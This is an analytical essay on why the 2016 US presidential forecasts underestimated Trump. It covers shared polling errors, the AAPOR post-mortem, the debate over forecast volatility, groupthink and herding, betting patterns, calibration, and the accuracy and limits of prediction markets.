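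Before the vote, Linzer, of the Daily Kos model, wrote on Votamatic that correlated errors across many states in the same election were "historically not that large, or that common". His evidence came from 2012, when the polls underestimated Obama slightly on average but overestimated him in 22 states. In the fifteen closest states, Obama beat his polls in eight and Mitt Romney beat his in seven, and the polls missed the margin by more than 3 points in only one.

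This evidence shows how state errors scattered in one election, but not how much their average moves from one election to the next, which was the risk for Clinton. In 2016, every state's error could have shifted five points toward Trump without changing the scatter around the average.

After the election, Linzer tested whether a few bad pollsters had skewed his forecast. He reran the model without SurveyMonkey and UPI/CVoter, which had supplied 29 percent of his polls. The forecast hardly changed, which suggests that the error was spread across most of the industry. He conceded he should have allowed more uncertainty for undecided voters, but maintained that no reasonable model based on the polls could have predicted a Trump win. He was right that FiveThirtyEight had simply trusted the polls less, but this doesn't excuse the other forecasters, since deciding how far to trust the polls is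 a large part of their job.

### How large shared errors usually are

Past polling errors support more caution than Wang or Linzer showed. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014 with the results. The polls typically missed a candidate's share of the two-party vote by 3.5 points, and therefore the lead by 7 points. These errors are about twice what most pollsters' stated margins of error imply.

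They then separated the errors particular to each poll from the errors shared by all polls of the same race. The shared error averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in state-level presidential races. These are errors in vote share, so the average shared error on the lead in a presidential race was about 2.4 points. If such errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 3 points, and a candidate leading by 3 points in a state has roughly an 84 percent chance of winning it.

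Polls taken a month before an election were about as wrong as polls taken in the last week. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues inferred that voters changing their minds explains little of the error in those final weeks. They suspected common faults in the way pollsters reach people and guess who will vote. They also found that errors in races for different offices in the same state were moderately correlated, at 0.39 to 0.50, but they did not measure the correlation between states. Their results therefore support a wide error range for each state but don't show exactly how closely a modeller should tie Michigan to Wisconsin.

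Wang called the 2016 polling error enormous and Linzer called it massive, while FiveThirtyEight called it modest and in line with history in its post-mortem. FiveThirtyEight was right about the national polls, but misses of 4 to 6 points in the Midwest were around twice the historical average for a state-level presidential race. Errors of that size are uncommon, but a model that treats them as almost impossible is overconfident.

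### What went wrong with the polls

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, had already set up a committee to review that year's polling. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, by Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, reported its findings. National polls gave Clinton a 3.2-point lead and she won the popular vote by 2.1 points, which made them among the most accurate since 1936. The serious errors were in state polls, especially in the Upper Midwest. Polls had shown Clinton narrowly ahead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, but Trump won all three by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

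The committee found good evidence for two causes, one of which was a late shift in voters' choices. About 13 percent of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and Trump won them by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. Compared with an even split among late deciders, this added about 4 points to his margin in Wisconsin and 2 each in Florida and Pennsylvania. FiveThirtyEight's averages missed by 6 points in Wisconsin and 5 in Pennsylvania, so late deciders could explain most of the Wisconsin miss but less than half of the one in Pennsylvania.

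The other cause was that many pollsters, particularly those polling individual states, did not adjust for education. College graduates are more likely to answer surveys, and in 2016 they were also more likely to support Clinton. Pollsters can correct for this by giving less weight to graduates' answers. Because so many left out this correction, taking more polls did not remove the error.

Kennedy and colleagues were less sure about the "shy Trump" theory, which holds that his supporters hid their preference from pollsters. More Trump voters than Clinton voters revealed their choice only after the election, but they may have either lied earlier or decided late. Other tests of the theory found no evidence for it. Gelman was sceptical too, because Trump beat his polls by the most in states such as West Virginia and North Dakota, where his supporters had little reason to be embarrassed.

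The committee couldn't determine how much turnout changes contributed, because the best data were not yet available. Trump's name came first on the ballot in Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida, but the effect was only about a third of a point.

FiveThirtyEight had suggested that national polls did so well because their errors partly cancelled. The polls underestimated Clinton among Hispanic voters and overestimated her among white voters without degrees, and on this account the errors offset each other nationally but not within states. Kennedy and colleagues concluded that the accuracy of the national polls did not come from two large errors cancelling. This matters to forecasters because a national average that is right by luck is a poor guide to the next election.

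Forecasters had no reliable way to know beforehand that they should lower Clinton's lead. The committee found that the direction of polling errors in any given election was close to a coin toss. Polls had underestimated the Democrats in 2000 and 2012. A modeller could only widen the range of possible errors, as FiveThirtyEight did.

Later elections slightly weaken the case for treating the direction of polling error as a coin toss. According to AAPOR's task force on the 2024 polls, final polls overstated Democratic margins by 3.1 points in 2016, 4.6 in 2020 and 2.7 in 2024. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, the average bias was under a point. Three fair coin tosses would all land the same way a quarter of the time, so the three presidential misses are only weak evidence of a lasting bias, and forecasters in 2016 didn't have that evidence.

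### Did the forecasts swing too much?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, objected to how the forecasts moved during the campaign. In *Election Predictions as Martingales* (2017), he proposed treating a forecast as a price at which the forecaster must be willing to buy or sell. Such a price should be a martingale, meaning that the best guess of its future value is its value today. If a forecaster's probability for Clinton predictably falls back after each rise, a trader can sell to the forecaster when the probability is high and buy back later at a profit.

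Taleb also argued that when much can still change before an election, the forecast should stay near 50 percent. He thought forecasters who claimed to be uncertain had made "stark errors" by giving Trump a 0.1 to 3 percent chance and by revising forecasts from 48 percent to 15 percent.

The mathematician Aubrey Clayton disagreed with Taleb in the journal that had published his argument. FiveThirtyEight's probability for Clinton had ranged from 55 to 85 percent over the last five months of the campaign, and *Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (Clayton, 2019) showed that a coherent forecast can swing this much. A forecaster who updates consistently by the rules of conditional probability automatically produces a martingale, without Taleb's financial model.

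Clayton also found a mistake in the claim that greater uncertainty makes forecasts steadier. When opinion is more volatile, a lead is more likely to disappear by election day, which moves the forecast toward 50 percent. But the polls also swing more, which moves it away from 50 percent, and the two effects cancel. In a race that starts out even and in which support drifts at random, the correct forecast halfway through the campaign is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 percent, whether the daily movements in support are large or tiny.

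In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb and Dhruv Madeka replied that the problem was abrupt changes over periods much shorter than five months, not a move from 55 to 85 percent within five months. Their argument uses the squared size of each change. If a coherent forecast starts at 50 percent, its squared changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, must add up to 0.25 on average. A sudden drop from 48 to 15 percent adds about 0.11 to that sum, while the same drop at one point a day adds only about 0.003.

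This is a usable test only over many elections. When Trump won, a forecast of 29 percent jumped to 100, and that change alone adds 0.50 to the sum of squared changes. Any upset would make a single campaign's forecasts look too volatile, even if they were all sound.

Clayton's defence depends on FiveThirtyEight having updated consistently, which he thought was safe to assume but Gelman did not. In a discussion under *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts and some other issues* (2020), Gelman wrote that the site's forecast was "clearly not using Bayesian updating", the consistent method Clayton had in mind. He added that polls tend to drift back after a swing and that a good forecast should already allow for this. FiveThirtyEight's post-mortem described its polls-only model as "notoriously aggressive" about following the polls of the day, even if that made the forecast swing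 more.

So a trader who expected the swings to fade might well have made money on average against the polls-only forecast. Clayton allowed for this, but he distinguished a bet with good odds from arbitrage, which makes a profit without any risk. In Nautilus, he suggested that Taleb could have made a better criticism by arguing that forecasters who have seen only mild movements in the polls may underestimate what could still happen, such as the FBI director's letter to Congress in late October.

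By election eve, opinion had little time left to move, and most of the remaining uncertainty was about whether the polls were right. Wang's forecast had held steady, but its steadiness was no help in judging whether they were.

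## Was the 2016 consensus groupthink?

Silver set out his full case for groupthink on 10 March 2017 in the article "There Really Was A Liberal Media Bubble". The Washington Times (2017) called it the ninth instalment of his series on how Trump had defied conventional wisdom.

### Silver's case against the press

Silver used a test from *The Wisdom of Crowds*, a book by the journalist James Surowiecki about when a crowd's combined judgement is good. The book lists four conditions: people have diverse opinions, they form them independently, the crowd is decentralised so that people can draw on local or specialised knowledge, and some method of aggregation combines their judgements into one. According to *The Not-So-Mystifying Power of Groupthink and Habits* (2017), Silver thought that political journalists met only the last condition.

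Part of Silver's evidence on diversity was that only 7 percent of journalists identified as Republicans in 2013, a figure the Ohio News Media Association quotes from his article. On independence, he described journalists as a pack. DePaolo, in *Nate Silver Concludes That ‘There Really is an Elite Media Bubble’*, quotes his remark that at conventions and debates "you can almost smell the conventional wisdom being manufactured". Silver argued that political experts rely heavily on one another's opinions, so a consensus reinforces itself until very strong evidence contradicts it. He thought Twitter made this worse.

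Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* gives Silver's main example, a New York Times article of 17 October that treated the race as effectively over and discussed only whether Clinton should seek a landslide or help other Democrats on the ballot. This example is weaker than it looks because the article came out three weeks before the vote and before the FBI director's letter to Congress, when Clinton's lead was larger than it was at the end.

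The politics of newsrooms can't be the whole explanation either, because people who badly wanted Trump to win also expected him to lose. Linzer (2016), in *Poll Aggregation in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, pointed out that neither campaign expected a Trump victory, even though campaigns have private polls that are supposedly better than the public ones. Kennedy and colleagues wrote that the result shocked even Trump's own pollsters. Those pollsters didn't work in liberal newsrooms, and they had good reason to look for favorable news about their candidate.

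### What Janis meant by groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis used "groupthink" for what happens when the members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. In *Groupthink*, he examined how clever people could make disastrous decisions together. One of his cases was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy approved with a group of distinguished advisers.

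Irving Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on doubters, keep quiet about their own doubts and mistake silence for unanimity. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the group. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, for example, strongly objected to the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum to President Kennedy but said little in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside and told him not to push the matter because the president had made up his mind.

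In Janis's account, members come to share the group's norms so fully that they suppress criticism without meaning to. He did not think fear of punishment was the main cause, and he thought the danger grew as the group became more close-knit.

Later tests mostly failed to support that last claim. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies. Some experimenters made groups close-knit by putting friends together, and others by telling strangers they had compatible personalities. Closeness had little consistent effect, and in one experiment the members of the less close groups censored themselves more. Leadership mattered more, with groups generally considering fewer facts or solutions when the leader pushed a preferred answer. In 1992, Tetlock and several colleagues studied ten historical decisions, including the Bay of Pigs, and similarly found that faults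 in a group's structure and procedures predicted groupthink but closeness did not.

Aldag (2022), in an article also called *Groupthink*, was harsher. He cited an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 predictions of the theory. Two held up, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. Aldag also complained that people call any group behaviour that precedes a bad outcome groupthink. Janis himself wanted to see practically all of the symptoms, along with the conditions he thought produced them, before applying the term.

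The 2016 press doesn't meet that standard. Thousands of reporters worked for rival organisations and had no joint decision to make. They did have similar backgrounds, a condition Janis later added to his list, but they had no common leader pushing an answer, which is one of the conditions with the best experimental support. Silver's claim makes more sense as one about ordinary conformity, in which journalists moved toward the common view to fit in. Psychologists had demonstrated this kind of pressure well before Janis wrote.

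### Four reasons why forecasters agree

Conformity is only one possible reason for a lopsided consensus, and an outsider who sees twenty people give the same forecast can't tell which reason applies.

Another is an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy those before them. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992. In a simple example based on their model, Clinton and Trump are equally likely to win a state, and several reporters each hear one private tip about the winner that is right two times in three. The reporters announce their predictions in turn, and each hears the earlier predictions but not the tips behind them.

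Ana's tip favours Clinton, so she predicts Clinton. Ben's tip also favours Clinton, and he predicts the same. If his had favoured Trump, the two tips would have cancelled out and he would have gone with his own. Cal's tip favours Trump. He can work out that Ana and Ben both had Clinton tips, so the evidence is two tips to one, which gives Clinton a two in three chance. He predicts Clinton, as he would have done whatever his own tip was, so Dee learns nothing from his prediction. She and everyone after her are in the same position as Cal.

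Ana's and Ben's tips are both wrong one time in nine and both right four times in nine. If they disagree, the process effectively starts again with the next two reporters. One cascade in five therefore settles on the wrong candidate, even if a hundred reporters join it. If the hundred had pooled their tips instead, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

Someone who hears a hundred matching predictions and counts them as a hundred independent tips will be almost certain that Clinton will win, although her chance is only 80 percent. A contract that pays $1 if Trump wins would be a bargain at 5 cents but not at 20. Nobody in the example is foolish or afraid to speak up, and most cascades reach the right answer.

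The cascade also depends on reporters naming only a winner. If Cal had given a probability, he would have said 67 percent after a Trump tip and 89 percent after a Clinton tip, and Dee could have worked out which tip he had heard. Pundits who only name a winner are therefore more prone to cascades than forecasters who publish percentages.

Forecasters may also copy others to protect their reputations. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled this behaviour among investment managers in 1990. In their model, able managers tend to receive the same accurate information, while less able managers receive only noise. An employer will therefore suspect that a manager who departs from the others lacks ability. A manager who fails alongside everyone else can share the blame. Managers can therefore benefit from copying a decision they privately think is wrong.

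The last possibility is that forecasters use the same faulty evidence without influencing one another. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation.

| Cause | Why people agree | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | They want to fit in | People express more doubt in private than in public |
| Information cascade | They infer that earlier forecasters knew something | Later forecasts follow earlier ones and add little information |
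| Reputation | Being wrong alone costs more than being wrong together | Published numbers are closer together than chance would allow |
| Shared evidence | They use the same polls or methods | People who work separately miss in the same direction |

### Did pollsters herd?

Pollsters can herd by adjusting their figures to match other polls or by withholding results that look odd. Griffin (2016), in *US election polls could show Hillary Clinton win over Donald Trump*, warned on 7 November, the day before the vote, that herding might account for Clinton's apparent lead. Jonathan Brown, a California pollster, gave a reputational motive for herding in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report 2016 election polls were generally correct*, saying that some pollsters think it "better to be wrong with everyone" than to be wrong alone.

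The AAPOR committee did not try to work out what part herding played in 2016, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Kennedy, the lead author, said there was a fair amount of evidence that herding is real and that she expected someone to study its role in that election. She added that the committee consisted of 13 unpaid volunteers with a strict timetable.

The national polls converged late in the campaign. Hot Air's *First thoughts on polling problems in the 2016 U.S. elections* (2016), which reprints a note from the polling firm YouGov, describes wide disagreement three weeks before the vote, when a few polls gave Clinton double-digit leads and others showed a close race. YouGov acknowledged that herding might explain the convergence but thought it more likely that pollsters used similar methods with a common defect. As one of the pollsters, YouGov had an interest in that explanation.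 But its own polls had moved very little during those weeks, and its final published lead for Clinton was 3.6 points, so it had not needed to move far to join the others.

The Wisconsin polls provide little evidence that pollsters there copied one another. Kennedy and colleagues found that 13 polls from the final two weeks had Clinton ahead by 2 to 12 points, a range of 10. If 13 pollsters each interviewed 800 people at random, chance alone would typically put about 11 points between the highest and lowest leads, so the polls were not conspicuously close together. This is a crude test, because differences in method should have spread the polls further apart and some samples were larger or smaller than 800.

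The polls were much more alike in the direction of their errors. Across the 55 polls in Wisconsin, Ohio, Minnesota and Pennsylvania, the average size of the error was the same as the average error in Clinton's favour. That can only happen if all or nearly all of the polls overstated her position.

Pollsters who share a method can produce this pattern without copying each other. The University of New Hampshire's final poll put Clinton 11 points ahead in the state, which she won by 0.4 points. When the university reweighted the same interviews to correct for having too many graduates, the poll showed a tie. Its poll director, Andrew Smith, had left out the correction because it had made no difference in earlier elections, when his poll had been consistently accurate. He was relying on his own record rather than following other pollsters. Many others had made the same choice. By the committee's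 count, only 27 percent of final Wisconsin polls and 18 percent of final Michigan polls adjusted for education.

A bettor also can't tell from suspected herding which way the polls are wrong. According to the YouGov note, 35 of the last 36 polls in 2012 underestimated Obama's lead. Someone who noticed pollsters herding that year and bet against the favourite would have lost.

### Did the forecasters copy one another?

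The poll-based models' forecasts varied too widely for the modellers to have been conforming. Most of them underestimated how wrong the polls could be, but Wang and Linzer each made that mistake from their own reading of past elections.

Incentives could also have pushed forecasters the other way. Earlier in 2016, the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argued that FiveThirtyEight and the New York Times were under pressure to create suspense because they needed readers to keep coming back, while academics were not rewarded for page views. If so, media forecasters gained by making the race look close, which would have moved their forecasts away from the consensus. But incentives alone can explain almost any forecast after the fact, and FiveThirtyEight had a better justification for its larger allowance for error, which was based on the record of past polls.

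The crowd at Good Judgment Open depended on others more directly. Beckwith found that almost 54 percent of the citations in members' comments led to just eight websites, so the crowd hardly met Surowiecki's conditions of diversity and independence. But copying made the crowd as good as its sources, and its favourite was FiveThirtyEight.

Beckwith also found signs that members preferred the Democrats. He analysed the comments on twelve questions that set Democrats against Republicans, and on nine of them members used more positive language when raising the Democrats' chances. They still gave Trump a 25 percent chance, so although they may have hoped for a Clinton win, they were not certain of it.

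The clearest sign of social pressure is the way others treated Silver. On the last weekend of the campaign, Ryan Grim, HuffPost's Washington bureau chief, published an article about him. According to Crikey, its headline accused Silver of "unskewing" the polls, a jibe at people who adjust polls until they get the answer they want. At the time, according to DePaolo, Silver gave Trump a 35.2 percent chance of winning and HuffPost gave him 2 percent. The two men then argued on Twitter.

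Pressure on a doubter is one of Janis's symptoms, and a junior reporter with the same doubts might have kept quiet. But Grim's own website gave Trump almost no chance, so he had a sincere reason to think Silver was wrong. Forecasters also have to be free to criticise each other's methods. Silver didn't give in to the pressure, and his forecast of Trump's chances stayed far above that of Grim's website. This exchange shows that dissent drew criticism, but not that the criticism changed any model's forecast. Shared polls and overconfidence are enough to explain the models' forecasts.

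### The press had less excuse

Journalists could see without a statistical model that the race was close, which should have made them less certain. Kennedy and colleagues cite the final state polling averages at RealClearPolitics, which publishes simple averages of polls. If each state had gone to the candidate who led there, Clinton would have won by 272 electoral votes to 266, so losing a single state could have cost her the presidency. In eight states with a combined 107 electoral votes, the average lead was three points or less.

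Some of the other information favoring Clinton was poor. The committee found that many prominent news stories treated early voting as good news for her, especially in Florida and North Carolina, both of which Trump won. Silver told the Harvard Gazette that reports of the campaigns' internal polls, which had Clinton far ahead, were even more misleading than the public polls. He also said the press had described the Electoral College as an advantage for Clinton when the data showed it was a serious disadvantage. He thought reporters had started from a story about her diverse coalition and interpreted the data to fit it.

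Journalists might have reached the same view through a cascade instead. Most are not statisticians, so it was reasonable for them to defer to people who were. Kennedy and colleagues concluded that the forecasts had helped establish the belief that Clinton was a "shoo-in". A reporter who saw half a dozen models give her at least an 85 percent chance could easily have taken them for independent confirmations, although they all relied on the same polls and shared the same underlying error.

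Simple deference to experts does not easily explain how reporters treated FiveThirtyEight. Silver was the best-known forecaster in the country and had called all fifty states correctly in 2012, so deferential reporters should have given his doubts a lot of weight, but many discounted him. Silver also said that the public had been much less confident of a Clinton win than the media were, which suggests that the certainty was particular to journalists. The public's doubt is limited evidence for this, because many voters expect their own candidate to win whatever the polls say.

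Conformity is therefore a more plausible explanation for the press than for the models, but the evidence is circumstantial. Establishing it would require showing that reporters kept doubts out of their stories, as Schlesinger kept his out of the meetings. Silver's account relies on how newsrooms are made up and how their coverage read. He was also a forecaster defending his own field, though he admitted clinging to a similar story himself during the Republican primaries.

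### What the betting pattern shows

Some people saw a similar bubble among gamblers. In the last days of the campaign, about 71 percent of the bets at the British bookmaker Ladbrokes were on Trump, but about 82 percent of the money was on Clinton. British bookmakers had seen much the same split before the June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which Leave won. Most of the bets had been on Leave and most of the money on Remain.

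One reading is that rich bettors set the odds by staking large sums on the outcome that everyone they knew expected, while a larger number of ordinary people, who had a better idea of the public mood, could only afford small bets. If so, a contrarian could back the side with more bettors, even if it had less money on it.

But a longshot would attract more bets, and smaller ones, even if the bettors on both sides were equally rich. Suppose Ladbrokes took 100 bets worth £1,000 in total. The 71 bets on Trump would total £180, or about £2.50 each, and the 29 on Clinton would total £820, or about £28 each. The average Clinton bet was therefore about eleven times as large.

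On Election Day, the odds implied a chance of about 24 percent for Trump and 78 percent for Clinton. To win £10 at those odds, a bettor had to stake about £3.15 on Trump or £35.45 on Clinton, which is also about eleven times as much. So if people on both sides wanted to win the same amount, the bets would have looked the way they did. Such a close match is partly coincidence, because the odds moved during those days and not everyone aims for the same winnings. But differences in wealth or social circle aren't needed to explain the split.

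The share of the money bet on Clinton adds little information beyond the odds. A bookmaker who wants to pay out similar amounts whoever wins needs the money on each candidate to be roughly proportional to that candidate's implied probability. Clinton's implied probability was 78 percent, so a balanced book would have had about 78 percent of the money on her, close to the actual 82 percent.

The number of bets doesn't work as a forecast either. Someone who put £3 on Trump may have thought that he would probably lose but the odds were generous, or may just have wanted a chance at a big payout. A fair test of the bubble theory would compare the split in races the favourite won with the split in races the favourite lost, after allowing for the odds. Two upsets in five months made the pattern famous, but they can't show that it predicts upsets.

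Even if the large bettors were in a bubble, the price they helped to set gave Clinton a lower chance of winning than most of the models did. Betting also does little to help people fit in, because nobody else has to know about it. A columnist who was afraid to write that Trump might win could still have bought Trump contracts at 20 cents. Conformity in what people say about an election therefore doesn't have to affect the price, but faulty polls can affect it through every bettor who relies on them.

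## Was the 2016 result a failure of calibration or an ordinary upset?

The 2016 result looks like an ordinary upset for FiveThirtyEight, which gave Trump a 28.6 percent chance, and a serious warning for HuffPost, whose model gave him less than 2 percent. The market is harder to judge. It priced a Trump win at about 18 cents, which made it slightly likelier than rolling a six, but one election is very little evidence of whether that price was right.

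### What one result can show

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6 percent chance of winning and the market gave him 18 percent, so his win was about 1.6 times as likely if FiveThirtyEight was right as if the market was. Multiplying this number, called a likelihood ratio, by the odds a person gave beforehand that FiveThirtyEight rather than the market was right produces the odds they should give afterwards. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favour FiveThirtyEight by 1.6 to 1, which is 61 percent confidence.

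| Rival forecast | Trump's chance | What his win adds to the odds for FiveThirtyEight | Confidence in FiveThirtyEight after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | 25% | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| Market price | 18% | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| New York Times Upshot | 15% | 1.9 to 1 | 66% |
| Daily Kos | 8% | 3.6 to 1 | 78% |
| HuffPost (rounded) | 2% | 14 to 1 | 93% |
| Princeton Election Consortium | Under 1% | Over 28 to 1 | Over 96% |

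The last two rows are strong evidence, but they don't settle the question for someone who had good reasons to trust the other model. A person who had thought HuffPost ten times as likely to be right as FiveThirtyEight should have favoured FiveThirtyEight by only 1.4 to 1 after the election. The Princeton ratio also depends on which of Wang's numbers we grade. It drops to about 4 to 1 if we use the 7 percent in his last post.

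However, counting only who won ignores the size of the polling error. Wang had allowed for a typical shared polling error of 0.8 points and later put the actual error at 4. A miss five times the expected size is stronger evidence against his model than Trump's win alone. So 2016 does look like a failure of calibration for the models that gave Clinton a near-certain win.

Whether 2016 was a failure of calibration does not depend on which side of 50 percent a forecast fell. Calling every forecast that favoured Clinton wrong is the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy, and it treats giving Trump a 28.6 percent chance and giving him a 1 percent chance as the same mistake.

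Distinguishing FiveThirtyEight's forecast from the market's would take far longer. Suppose FiveThirtyEight gave the underdog a 29 percent chance and the market gave 18 percent in every election, and 29 percent was always right. Each upset would multiply the odds in favour of FiveThirtyEight's forecast by 29/18, or 1.61. Each win for the favourite would multiply them by 71/82, or 0.87, so three or four such wins would cancel one upset. In 83 elections we would expect about 24 upsets and 59 wins for the favourite, which gives combined odds of roughly 20 to 1. With a presidential election every four years, that would take more than three centuries. Distinguishing 29 percent from 2 percent to the same standard would take five or six elections.

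Scott Alexander made the same point about the 2024 election, using a coin as an example, in *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines being 90 percent sure that a coin is fair, with a 10 percent chance that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. One head should lower his confidence that it is fair to only 88 percent. If he had started at 50 percent, even five heads in a row would leave a 29 percent chance that the coin was fair, because five heads would be unlikely with either coin.

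Just before the 2024 election, Polymarket, an exchange where people trade with cryptocurrency, gave Trump about a 60 percent chance. Metaculus, where forecasters stake no money, gave him 50. Many people saw Trump's win as a triumph for Polymarket. Alexander had been 90 percent sure that Metaculus was the more accurate, and he lowered that to 88 after the result. His starting figure is open to dispute. It rested partly on the 2022 midterms, when every forecaster in his comparison that didn't use money beat every real-money market. But either result should barely have changed anyone's view, because the two forecasts were so close. Trump's win favored Polymarket by a ratio of only 1.2 to 1, which is even weaker evidence than the 1.6 to 1 between FiveThirtyEight and the market in 2016.

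### Have election markets done better than polls?

To judge the market's 18 percent, we need a record of election prices over many contests. The Iowa Electronic Markets have such a record going back to 1988. They limit each trader to $500 and offer two kinds of contract on presidential elections. One pays in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, and the other pays a dollar if the candidate wins the popular vote.

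The market's organizers found that its vote-share prices were closer to the final result than the latest poll on about three days out of four. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, confirmed this for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Prices missed the incumbent party's share by 2.4 points on average, while polls missed it by 4.5.

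They argued that this was the wrong comparison, because a price is a forecast of election day, while a poll records how people would vote now, and early leads tend to shrink. They turned the polls into forecasts by estimating, for each of the last 200 days of a campaign, how a poll on that day had related to the final vote in elections since 1952. They used only elections earlier than the one they were forecasting. 200 days before the election, each point a party had above 50 percent in the polls was worth less than 0.4 points on election day.

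With that correction, the poll-based forecasts of vote share were more accurate than the daily prices in three of the five elections. When the forecasts were converted into chances of winning, they were more accurate than the winner-take-all prices in all four elections that had such a market. Erikson and Wlezien concluded that traders expected campaigns to change more than they usually do. For example, during most of Bill Clinton's two winning campaigns, traders overestimated his opponents' chances of catching up.

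Four out of four is less decisive than it sounds, because each campaign supplied almost 200 daily prices but only one winner. If the favourite wins, a forecaster who was more confident in the favourite than the market was will score better on nearly every one of those days. In 2016 most poll-based models were again more confident than the market, but this time the market scored better. Erikson and Wlezien (2012) later acknowledged in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* that a proper head-to-head test needs more elections than modern markets have covered.

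That paper also found that betting markets predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polls existed than after. This may be because bettors used to collect their own information and now rely heavily on published polls. If so, bettors in 2016 mostly shared the polls' error, and the market price was not independent confirmation that Clinton was ahead.

Party primaries are a harder test, because voters can't simply follow their party. *Do betting markets outperform election polls?* (Wood, 2016) compares national polls with betting odds in primaries from 2008 to 2016. The odds explained 61 percent of the variation in results, only slightly more than the 57 percent explained by the polls. The polls did better from 200 to 100 days before the first primary.

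The 2016 Republican primary was the worst case for the bettors. Jeb Bush led the betting until October 2015, despite polling in single digits for more than three months. Marco Rubio then became favourite, while Trump led every national poll. Bettors did not firmly back Trump until January 2016, and his odds fell by more than 30 points when he lost the Iowa caucus. Wood suggested that they may have been reluctant to contradict informed opinion that Trump would fade. They also had some reason to doubt him, since betting against protest candidates had made money in earlier primaries. The primary is a better example of a betting consensus ignoring evidence than anything in the general election, when the polls had Clinton ahead. But a rule of backing whoever the experts dismissed would have lost money in those earlier primaries.

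### Why a price is not exactly what the crowd believes

Two markets can give different prices for the same event at the same time. Rothschild and Pennock noted that during the 2012 campaign, a contract on the Republican candidate Mitt Romney cost 19.6 cents on Betfair and 29.8 cents on Intrade, an exchange now closed. A trader who bought on Betfair and sold on Intrade would have made 10.2 cents before fees, whoever won. That gap is about as wide as the one between the market and FiveThirtyEight in 2016.

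Such gaps were still common twelve years later. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Prices for identical contracts differed across exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the differences peaked in the final two weeks. On the eve of the election, 93 percent of PredictIt's markets predicted the right outcome, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket.

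Those percentages don't show which exchange was best calibrated. If an exchange listed only contests with a 67 percent favourite and its prices were perfectly calibrated, the favourite would win 67 percent of the time. An exchange with more one-sided contests would have a higher percentage without forecasting any better.

Even on a single exchange, the price may differ from the traders' average belief. Manski's range of 3 to 33 percent for an 18-cent price is so wide because its two ends assume that traders hold very odd sets of beliefs. The average is lowest, at 3 percent (0.18 × 0.18), if the 18 percent of traders who buy Trump put his chance just above the price and everyone else thinks he has none. It is highest, at 33 percent (0.18 + 0.82 × 0.18), if the buyers are certain he will win and everyone else puts his chance just below 18 percent.

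Real beliefs are unlikely to be split so strangely, and Manski urged caution in applying the result to actual markets. But another consequence of his model also holds for ordinary crowds. Since 82 percent of the traders think the underdog's chance is lower than its price, the underdog is overpriced if the typical trader is right.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz checked how much this matters using the 2004 election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls showed that about 62 percent of the public thought he was more likely to win. They calculated the average belief that would fit both numbers under several assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk and the spread of their beliefs, and it was always close to 55 percent. But price and average belief are closest when the price is near 50 cents, and the gap could be wider at 18 cents.

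*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's result a red herring. It argued that supporters of prediction markets claim only that the price predicts well, and that Manski had not offered a better way of combining what people know. That reply is fair if only the forecast matters. Erikson and Wlezien's adjusted polls later provided a rival method, though they tested it on very few elections.

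Fees and stake limits also affect prices. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* adds fees to a model in which the price equals the true probability. A fee on winnings generally pulls the price away from that probability. A trading fee that is the same for both sides does not change the price, but it takes a larger share of the underdog buyer's stake. Kalshi's fee of about one cent is nearly 6 percent of an 18-cent stake and just over 1 percent of an 82-cent stake.

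A betting limit such as Iowa's $500 stops rich traders from dominating the price, but it also stops well-informed traders from correcting it. Intrade had no such limit. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) studied every trade in its 2012 presidential market and found widespread wishful thinking and a well-funded trader who had some success in manipulating the price.

### How far one large trader can move the price

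The 2024 election provided a bigger example of one trader apparently moving a market price. Until early October, Polymarket usually put Trump's chance of winning about 4 percentage points higher than Metaculus did. Then a French trader known as Theo began betting on Trump, staking what reporters estimated at $30 million to $75 million, and the gap grew to as much as 13 points. Alexander estimated that without Theo the final price would have been about 54 cents instead of 60. He argued that Trump's true chance shouldn't depend on how much money one trader had to bet.

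In theory, other traders should have bet against Theo until the price recovered. Alexander thought too few could do so. Americans needed several steps to get around the site's restrictions, and he guessed that a typical person willing to take them would risk about $2,000. At that rate, matching Theo's stake would have taken between 15,000 and 35,000 people.

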